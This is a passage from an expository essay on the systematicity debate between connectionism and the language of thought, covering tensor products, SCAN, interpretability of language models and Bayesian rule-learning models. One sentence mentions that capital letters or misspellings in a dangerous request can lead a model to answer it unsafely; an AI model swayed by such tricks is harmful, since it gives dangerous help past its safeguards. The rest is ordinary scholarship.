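Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agree that connectionism is a theory of implementation but deny that psychologists can ignore implementation. One way to add two numbers is to move 1 from the second to the first until the second is 0. For a million plus a million, this takes a million rounds. Most people answer in less than a second, and neurons are far too slow for that many steps, so the speed of the hardware rules out this theory of how people add. Implementation also affects errors. In a network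 that gives similar things similar patterns, damage can turn "peach" into "apricot", whereas a list of arbitrary symbols gives no reason to expect that mistake rather than any other.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, imagines two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, who meet the first cognitive psychologists. The behaviourists tell them that their theory is defective if it ignores conditioning and merely implements behaviourism if it accounts for it. They mistakenly treat conditioning as the whole of the mind. Similarly, a network could implement the Classical account of how thoughts combine and still offer a new account of perception, memory and movement.

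So the second half of the dilemma is a defeat for those who hoped to do without symbols altogether, but not much of one for connectionists like Touretzky, who built networks to run parts of LISP.

### Binding John to a role

Fodor and Pylyshyn's example has one node for each thought. They say it makes no difference if each "node" is really a pattern over many units. Lormand, who defends the language of thought, thinks it makes a large difference. If two thoughts are different patterns over the same units, any network with the hardware for one also has the hardware for the other. This still doesn't explain why a network that can produce the first pattern can also produce the second.

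Smolensky proposed a method for this, the tensor product. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as John and Mary, each bound to a role, such as agent (the one who loves) or patient (the one who is loved). Every filler and every role is a vector, which is a list of numbers. Let us choose these:

- John = (2, 1) and Mary = (1, 3)
- agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1)

If we simply added John and Mary, we would get (3, 4) whoever loved whom. To bind John to the agent role, we instead multiply each of John's numbers by each of the agent's numbers, which gives a square of four. We do the same for Mary and the patient role, and then add the two squares:

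```
John as agent     Mary as patient     both together
   2    2             1   -1             3    1
   1    1       +     3   -3       =     4   -2
```

To find the agent, we take each row of the result, multiply its numbers by the agent vector's numbers, and add. The first row gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 and the second gives 4 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 2. We divide both by 2, because multiplying the agent vector by itself in the same way gives 1 + 1 = 2. This leaves (2, 1), the vector for John. Mary's vector adds nothing to the answer because multiplying the agent and patient vectors together gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

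If Mary loves John, the same procedure gives a square with 3 and −1 in the top row and 4 and 2 in the bottom row. The four units that hold the first thought can therefore hold the second, and the same operation recovers the agent from either. (A full version would also need a role for "loves". For recovery to be exact with three roles, each role vector needs at least three numbers.)

### A wine glass

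In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the constituents of a tensor product are not actually present in it. When the expression (LOVES JOHN MARY) is in a computer's memory, the symbol JOHN is there too and can have effects. But the square for John as agent, with two 2s and two 1s, doesn't occur anywhere in the combined square. The units hold 3, 1, 4 and −2, and only those numbers have effects. The 3 can be described as 2 + 1, but also as 5 − 2. On their view, the constituents can't explain why a mind is systematic, because they are not there.

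An analogy with sound offers a good reply to this. When a flute and a cello play together, the air at any one point has a single pressure, the sum of the two sounds, and no part of that pressure is the flute's. But a wine glass that resonates at the flute's pitch will ring, and it will stop ringing if the flute stops, even if the cello keeps playing. The flute's contribution makes a difference because the glass responds to it. Similarly, John's contribution to the four numbers makes a difference if a later part of the network responds to it, as the procedure for finding the agent does.

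Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that systematicity should follow from the architecture as a matter of law, so it isn't enough for a network to happen to be systematic. Someone could wire a systematic network, but could just as easily wire one that can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can also represent "the last of the Mohicans". Hadley observes that if Fodor and McLaughlin are right, their objection probably applies to every existing connectionist system, not only Smolensky's.

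But it also applies to Classical systems, as the LISP program that always puts JOHN first shows. Chalmers replies that a brain wired differently might not be systematic either, and nobody thinks this makes human systematicity an accident. For Chalmers, the important question is whether a network of the right kind would become systematic under any normal conditions of development. In 1993 nobody could answer that. Fodor was not persuaded, and repeated in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) that Smolensky's solution didn't work.

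### Passives without unpacking

It was also unclear whether a network could, in practice, use such compressed structures without first taking them apart. Lormand imagines little people in the head who save space on their blackboards by replacing long sentences with arbitrary abbreviations. They can store the abbreviations, but they have to write out the full sentences again before reasoning with them. If networks work like this, they still need a language of thought for reasoning.

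Chalmers had already shown that networks could skip this step when turning active sentences into passive ones. One network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units. There were five choices for each of the subject, verb and object, which made 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A second network learned to turn the compressed form of an active sentence directly into the compressed form of its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 results decoded to the correct passive, and the reverse task was equally accurate.

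This shows that a network can respond to the structure of a sentence without extracting the words. It is weaker evidence that networks can handle new combinations, because the first network had already learned to compress all 250 sentences, and the second had seen more than half of the pairs. Chalmers acknowledged that people don't need to see half of all possible sentences to learn the passive, and did not offer the network as a model of learning. Several more networks of this kind followed, but *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major supporter of the Classical view was known to have conceded in print.

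### From "jump" to "jump twice"

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published a stricter test called SCAN, in which a network reads a command in simplified English and has to produce a series of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" becomes a left turn followed by WALK. SCAN has 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time.

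After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. In a second test, the training set included "jump" only by itself, but included the other verbs in all their combinations, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". A person who learned the verb this way would know at once what "jump twice" means. The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. In another test, the networks trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that needed 24 or more. The best one got about 21% right.

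In these results, the networks look much like the tourist with the phrase book. The 99.8% score is misleading because it came from an easy test, in which every word had already appeared in many combinations during training.

Language models soon did much better. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into shorter ones and solve those in order. The model then got at least 99% of SCAN right, including the long commands. However, a model that writes out the shorter commands as text is using expressions with literal constituents, so this result provides little evidence about whether it could succeed without them.

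Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with an experiment on people. They showed 25 participants 14 examples from a made-up language in which words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. One word might mean a red circle and another "three times". The participants then interpreted ten new instructions and got about 81% right.

Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small languages of this kind. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network could not succeed by memorizing them and had to learn to infer their meanings from the examples and combine them. It got about 82% right and made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, because its training had included such mistakes. When they used a similar method on SCAN, the network got fewer than 1% of the new "jump" commands wrong, but it still failed on all the commands that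 needed longer series of actions than it had seen.

This result partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a mechanism. The network's architecture allows it to be unsystematic, but practice at combining things makes it much more systematic. The result does not show that children get the right kind of practice.

### Sentences that nobody wrote before

Language models aren't trained specifically to be systematic, but they routinely combine familiar parts in new ways. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. They also describe some lapses. For example, capital letters or misspellings in a dangerous request can lead a model to answer it unsafely.

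McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested GPT-OSS-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, on six tasks. One was Chalmers's old task of forming passives, but with much harder sentences, which could have subjects such as "the swimmer who the polite politician advised". The model got 94% of the passives right, 76% of the logical syllogisms, and more than 96% on each of the other four tasks, which were arithmetic, predicting what short programs do, changing tenses and forming questions.

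### Tensor products that nobody built

McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, mainly wanted to know what goes on inside such networks. They suspected that networks learn on their own to use something like tensor products. To test this, they guess which roles a network uses, write a tensor-product formula with those roles, and adjust the numbers in the formula until its vectors are as close as possible to the network's. Then they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

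McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that reverse a list of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. When the roles were each letter's position counted from both ends of the list, the networks got at least 99.98% of the lists right with the formula's vectors. They did very badly when every letter had the same role, which left order out of the formula. The formula without order worked for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which don't need the original order. McCoy and colleagues also tried roles based on a letter's neighbours, like the groups of three sounds in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network. These worked less well, although they gave the formula 729 roles to adjust instead of 21.

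They then replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the input in each of the six tasks. With roles suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

A further experiment bears directly on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. The researchers give GPT-OSS the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists." They then subtract the numbers for "polite" as an adjective of the object and add the numbers for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model should now respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists." In the tense task, it did so 98% of the time when they moved adjectives this way. Across 31 kinds of change, the average was about 90%. The constituents are spread over all the numbers, as they are in Smolensky's squares, but changing one constituent has the expected effect.

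McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model has a separate, arbitrary code for every pair, such as one for "polite-describing-the-object". Fodor and Pylyshyn had pointed out that a network with unstructured codes for "John-as-agent" and "John-as-patient" would not explain systematicity, since someone could have one code without the other. McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out of the examples they used to fit the formula. The formula still predicted the model's vectors for those pairs much better than chance in every task except arithmetic. It could not have done so if the code for each pair were arbitrary.

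The method requires researchers to guess the roles, and a formula that works doesn't show how the network computes its vectors or how it later uses them. Structured codes also don't guarantee good performance on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier networks that were trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop structured codes only for the combinations in its training data.

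Other researchers have looked at the operations. In 2025 Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues studied how language models, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, continue patterns of the form A-B-A, where A and B can be any two words or pieces of words. They found three groups of attention heads, which are components that carry information from one place in the text to another. The first group marks each word as an A or a B, whatever the word is. The second uses those marks to predict that an A comes next. The third fetches the word that A stands for. This is close to what the whale rule does with X and Y. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) likewise conclude in their overview of such research, *Understanding Large Language Models*, that language models contain circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning.

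### Was Fodor right?

Supporters of Fodor can welcome these findings. The designers of GPT-OSS trained it to predict text and then to be useful. Without anyone building in roles and fillers, it developed codes in which the same word can fill different roles, which is much of what Fodor said a systematic mind must have. McCoy and colleagues say their results count against the view that the success of neural networks lets us do without symbols.

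But Fodor can't easily accept this support, because he and McLaughlin had denied that tensor products have real constituents. If they were right, GPT-OSS is largely systematic without real constituents, and the 1988 argument fails. Otherwise, the language model may have something like a language of thought, but then Smolensky's 1990 answer was a good one, and a thought's constituents don't have to be present in the literal way that Fodor required.

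The case against Fodor is that a network can become systematic through training, so its architecture doesn't have to guarantee it. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, starts with random weights and could learn either a systematic or an unsystematic set of responses. Training makes it systematic. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that people's ability to combine ideas is no longer good evidence that their minds use symbols, since networks now have a similar ability.

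Language models are a strong objection to the claim that only a system designed around symbols could be systematic, but they are less convincing as an explanation of human systematicity. They learn from text that is systematic because people wrote it, so they don't explain how people became systematic. And if Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that animal thought is also systematic, some minds are systematic without learning any language.

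A third answer is that the dilemma is flawed because it treats implementation as all or nothing. A computer running LISP implements its lists exactly, but McCoy and colleagues think that networks only approximate symbol systems, as Smolensky argued in 1988. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector that a language model produces at the full stop. It got 71% of the sentences right with vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% with the formula's versions of those vectors, which it had never trained on. This supports their view, because the formula seems to be a cleaned-up version of a structure that the model has only roughly.

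This third answer fits the evidence on language models best, though it doesn't settle how much of Fodor's theory survives. If the departures from exact symbols are just noise, the Classical description includes nearly everything a psychologist would want, and Fodor was mostly right about such systems. If the departures help the system, for instance by letting plausibility influence how a model interprets a sentence, the Classical description leaves out part of how the system thinks. McCoy and colleagues suspect the second but have not shown it. They also suggest looking for tensor products in recordings of brain activity, which would test Fodor's claims about people more directly.

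## Later language-of-thought models that learn rules and programs

The systematicity debate concerned which thoughts a mind can have. Since the 2000s, many supporters of the language of thought have instead studied which rule a person will settle on after seeing a few examples. Their models treat a concept as an expression in an inner language and use probability to choose between expressions. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg (2015), in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, hold that our knowledge is productive and also comes in degrees, because we are often unsure.

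### Three red squares

A model of this kind has a small set of primitives, such as RED, SQUARE, "and", "or" and "not", and a grammar for combining them. It scores each expression by Bayes's rule:

P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule)

The prior, P(rule), is the probability of the rule before seeing any examples. The likelihood, P(data | rule), is the probability of the examples if the rule is correct. Their product is proportional to the probability of the rule given the examples. Longer expressions usually have lower priors because building them takes more choices from the grammar, each with a probability below 1.

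Suppose someone is learning the invented word "dax" and considers only the rules "red" and "red and square". Each symbol in a rule halves its prior probability. "Red" has one symbol and a prior of 1/2, while "red and square" has three and a prior of 1/8, so "red" is four times as probable before the learner sees any examples.

A teacher now picks examples at random from the daxes. There are ten red objects, and five of them are square. If daxes are the red things, the chance of picking any particular red square is 1 in 10. If daxes are the red squares, it is 1 in 5. Each red square therefore doubles the odds for the longer rule:

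| Red squares seen | Odds of "red" to "red and square" | Probability that a red circle is a dax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

All the examples fit "red", but it becomes less probable than the longer rule because, if "red" were correct, it would be a growing coincidence that every example was square. A single red circle among the examples would rule out the longer rule. The preference for the longer rule also depends on how the teacher chose the examples. If the teacher had picked objects at random from everything in the room and then said whether each was a dax, the red squares would have fitted both rules equally well, and "red" would have remained more probable.

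Both rules are exact, but the learner's belief about the red circle changes by degrees. This answers an old objection to rules, which is that people find some members of a category more typical than others. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum argued that applying rules and judging similarity are both special cases of Bayesian learning.

### Amoebas

*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) tests a model that allows for mistakes in the examples. Each example that a rule gets wrong multiplies the rule's likelihood by a fixed fraction, so a short rule with a few exceptions can score higher than a long rule with none. In a classic set of nine examples, one short rule gets seven right and a rule with four conditions gets all nine. The model favors short rules when its assumed rate of mistakes is fairly high and the long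 rule when that rate is low.

The model's predictions for this set matched people's judgments closely, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Two older models did about as well but needed at least four adjustable parameters, while this model needed only one.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 47 students looked at drawings of amoeba-like creatures. The creatures had seven features that varied, such as whether they had fins, and each feature had two possibilities, making 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, creatures. For each invented species, a student saw three to six members and two non-members for up to half a minute, and then classified all 128 creatures. After the researchers fitted two numbers to each set of answers, the model's probabilities closely matched how often students said a creature belonged to the species (R² = 0.97). Most students seemed to use rules with only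 one or two features.

One student's answers agreed with a one-feature rule for 97% of the creatures. That rule fitted only four of the five examples the student had seen, and an equally short rule fitted all five. Goodman and colleagues suggest that each person holds one rule, or a few, drawn at random according to the rules' probabilities. If so, the model can predict a group well but not which rule a particular student will pick.

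### Counting ducks

Some critics had found Carey's account of how children learn number words vague or circular. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) turned a version of it into a working program in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*.

Children take about a year to learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean, one word at a time. A child who knows only the first two will give you two toys if you ask for two, but a handful if you ask for five. At about three and a half, children suddenly work out the meanings of all the other number words they can recite.

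In the model, the meaning of the number words is an expression that takes a set of objects and returns a word. This is the correct one:

```
(if (singleton? S)
    "one"
    (next (L (set-difference S (select S)))))
```

S is the set, and L stands for the whole expression, so the expression refers to itself. Given three ducks, the program finds that S has more than one member, removes a duck and applies the expression to the other two. It removes another duck and applies the expression to the last one, which gives "one". It then moves one word along the counting list for each duck it removed, and reaches "three".

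Piantadosi and colleagues trained the program on simulated pairs of sets and words. They matched the word frequencies to speech recorded around young children, in which "one" is by far the most common number word. With little data, the best expression is short and handles only "one". Expressions that also cover "two" and then "three" replace it as the data accumulate, and the self-referring expression eventually replaces those because it explains every number word.

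Critics had asked why children don't conclude that counting starts again after some number, as hours do on a clock. The program can represent such a system, and it learned one that starts again after five when it was given data that fit that pattern. It didn't learn a circular system from ordinary data, because such a system needs a longer expression and makes wrong predictions.

The model's weak point is its prior for expressions that refer to themselves. With no special penalty, the program adopts such an expression too early, roughly after learning "one". In the main simulation, the researchers reduced the prior of these expressions by a factor of about 70 billion. Much larger penalties also give the right order of stages, so they didn't have to choose the number precisely, but the model can't predict when a child will reach this stage. The model also starts with tests for sets of one,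 two and three objects. Fodor's objection to concept learning still applies, since the program only selected an expression that its language could already build.

### Drawing a square

Sablé-Meyer, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *A language of thought for the mental representation of geometric shapes*, applied the same idea to vision. In their language, a shape is a program for drawing it. Dehaene (2024), one of the researchers, gives the program for a square in a lecture:

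`Repeat (4) { Concatenate ( Trace() , Turn() ) }`

The program draws a line, turns, and does this four times. The other primitives include simple numbers and fractions. If people remember shapes as programs, a shape should be harder to remember the longer its shortest program is. Two experiments supported this prediction.

In an earlier study, *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues (2021) showed people and baboons six four-sided figures, one of which was different. People found the odd one more easily among regular shapes such as squares than among irregular ones, although the researchers had altered it by the same amount each time. Trained baboons did no better with regular shapes. According to *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain*, neural networks built to recognize objects could account for the baboons' behaviour,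 but explaining people's behaviour required exact properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

However, a mind could detect right angles and parallel sides without combining them into a program, so the comparison with baboons is better evidence for abstract features than for a grammar. The contrast with neural networks has also weakened, since *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2024) reported that larger networks handle such shapes much more like people do.

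### Do infants have "not"?

Most of these models assume that "and", "or" and "not" are built in. If those symbols belong to an unlearned language of thought, creatures that can't speak might have them too. In a common test, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and then shows that one cup is empty. Apes and toddlers often choose the other cup. They may have reasoned "A or B; not A; therefore B", but they may also have avoided the empty cup without reasoning about the other one.

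Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey used four cups to distinguish between these explanations. They hid one sticker in each of two pairs of cups and showed that one cup was empty. Its partner therefore had to contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair had a 50% chance of containing one. A child who only avoided the empty cup would choose at random among the other three, picking the cup certain to hold a sticker a third of the time. Children aged three to five picked it more often than that, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not.

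A child might still succeed without logic by imagining just one possible arrangement, such as a sticker in the partner cup and another in the left cup of the other pair, and treating it as a fact. Choosing between those two cups, the child would be right half the time. Success above a third is therefore not enough to show that the child used logic, and three-year-olds can already talk. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers disagree about whether infants have "not" by 12 months or only by 17 to 19 months.

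### What has changed since the 1970s

The counting program would have looked familiar to Winograd because its notation resembles Scheme, a dialect of LISP, and it finds good expressions by search. It makes random changes to small parts of an expression and tends to keep those that make the expression more probable. The search ran for a million steps at each setting, and Piantadosi and colleagues don't claim that children do anything similar. Combinatorial explosion also remains a problem. A later program that learned rules for changing lists of numbers tried up to 500,000 candidates for each new example.

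These models differ from MYCIN mainly in that they learn their rules from examples and calculate the probabilities, whereas doctors and programmers wrote MYCIN's rules and decided how certain each one was. People still choose the primitives, and their choice can make a concept much easier or harder to learn. The tests of psychological accuracy are also stricter than Newell and Simon's comparisons with a few transcripts. The newer models have to predict how whole groups of people will answer, including their mistakes, on examples that weren't used to fit the models.

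### A language model learns what is "wudsy"

By that standard, symbolic models had a clear lead over other theories of rule learning for years. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) challenged that lead with four experiments in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. The experiments used 112 rules and people's answers from *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016). Participants in the original study saw up to five shapes at a time, guessed which were "wudsy", and then learned the correct answers. The rule might be "blue or small", or "the same shape as a yellow object".

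The first experiment gave ten language models the same task in words. Over the last quarter of the objects, the best model, Gemma-7B, was right 84.0% of the time, and people were right 83.5% of the time.

In the second, GPT-4 had to state its rule as well as use it. For rules that need only "and", "or" and "not", its answers agreed with its stated rule 96% of the time. But its final rule was equivalent to the correct one in only 44% of cases, compared with 82% for the symbolic model. It tended to string features together, as in "rectangle or circle or (blue triangle)", where the symbolic model had "(not triangle) or blue". This may not make GPT-4 a worse model of people, since nobody has good data on the rules people use in this task.

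For the third experiment, Loo and colleagues trained Gemma further on people's answers, as others had done with the symbolic model. On new lists of objects, Gemma accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's responses, significantly more than the symbolic model. A copy trained on the correct answers got more objects right but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so the close match wasn't just a result of learning the rules well.

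The last experiment left 20 rules out of the training, and Gemma matched people just as well on these rules, which used familiar parts. But the extra training hardly helped when a rule depended on which colour was in the majority, an idea missing from the training.

This is good evidence that a network can predict human rule learning without built-in logical symbols. It is less clear what the network explains. The researchers adjusted about 2% of Gemma's connection strengths, more than 100 million numbers, to fit people's answers. Even then, it performed at chance on the rule "same color as another object", which people and the symbolic model both learned. Loo and colleagues also acknowledge that the network might use the same logical concepts as the symbolic model and differ only in how it chooses between rules.

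### The defenders' reply

Supporters of symbolic models have begun to use language models. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) represents each hypothesis as a short English description paired with a Python program. A language model generates the hypotheses, and the method uses Bayes's rule to weight them by how short the description is and how well the program fits the examples.

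They tested it on 250 rules for changing lists of numbers. With only five suggestions at a time, it predicted which rules people find hard far better than the older program, which tried up to 500,000. It also matched people better than a language model alone did. The researchers deliberately left out reasoning models, so the results don't show that the strongest current systems would do badly. They suggest that the search in the earlier models was a poor account of how people think of hypotheses, and the defenders now use a neural network to propose them.

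LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied people's mistakes on ARC, a set of puzzles in which people work out how one coloured grid turns into another. They took a program for the correct solution, had a language model suggest small edits, and kept the edited programs that produced a person's exact wrong answer. This method reproduced 49% of 7,402 wrong answers, changing about three lines on average. The resulting programs were shorter than the correct ones, even after allowing for the method's tendency to shorten programs, so people seem to settle for rules that are too simple.

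But the method also reproduced about half of language models' mistakes, though nobody had built those models to run such programs. A program can therefore describe an answer without having produced it, just as Dreyfus had said that equations describe the planets' motion without producing it. Griffiths and colleagues accept symbolic models as descriptions of the problems that minds solve, and think neural networks increasingly explain how minds solve them. Fodor's theory requires more than a description, because it holds that the symbols themselves cause our thoughts.

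The order in which people see examples affects the rule they infer, which gives some evidence about how they learn. When people guess a category of numbers from 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39, in that order, they tend to settle on numbers around 30. If 31 comes second to last, they tend to settle on multiples of three and ignore 31. An exact Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion both times, since multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same result. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' model keeps only a limited number of hypotheses and revises them as it goes, so order affects it as it does people. When people also had to memorize three other numbers, their first impressions influenced them even more, and the researchers reproduced this by cutting the model's hypotheses from 70 to 20. This is what you would expect if people keep a few explicit hypotheses in mind,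 though a neural network that learns from one example at a time can also depend on their order.
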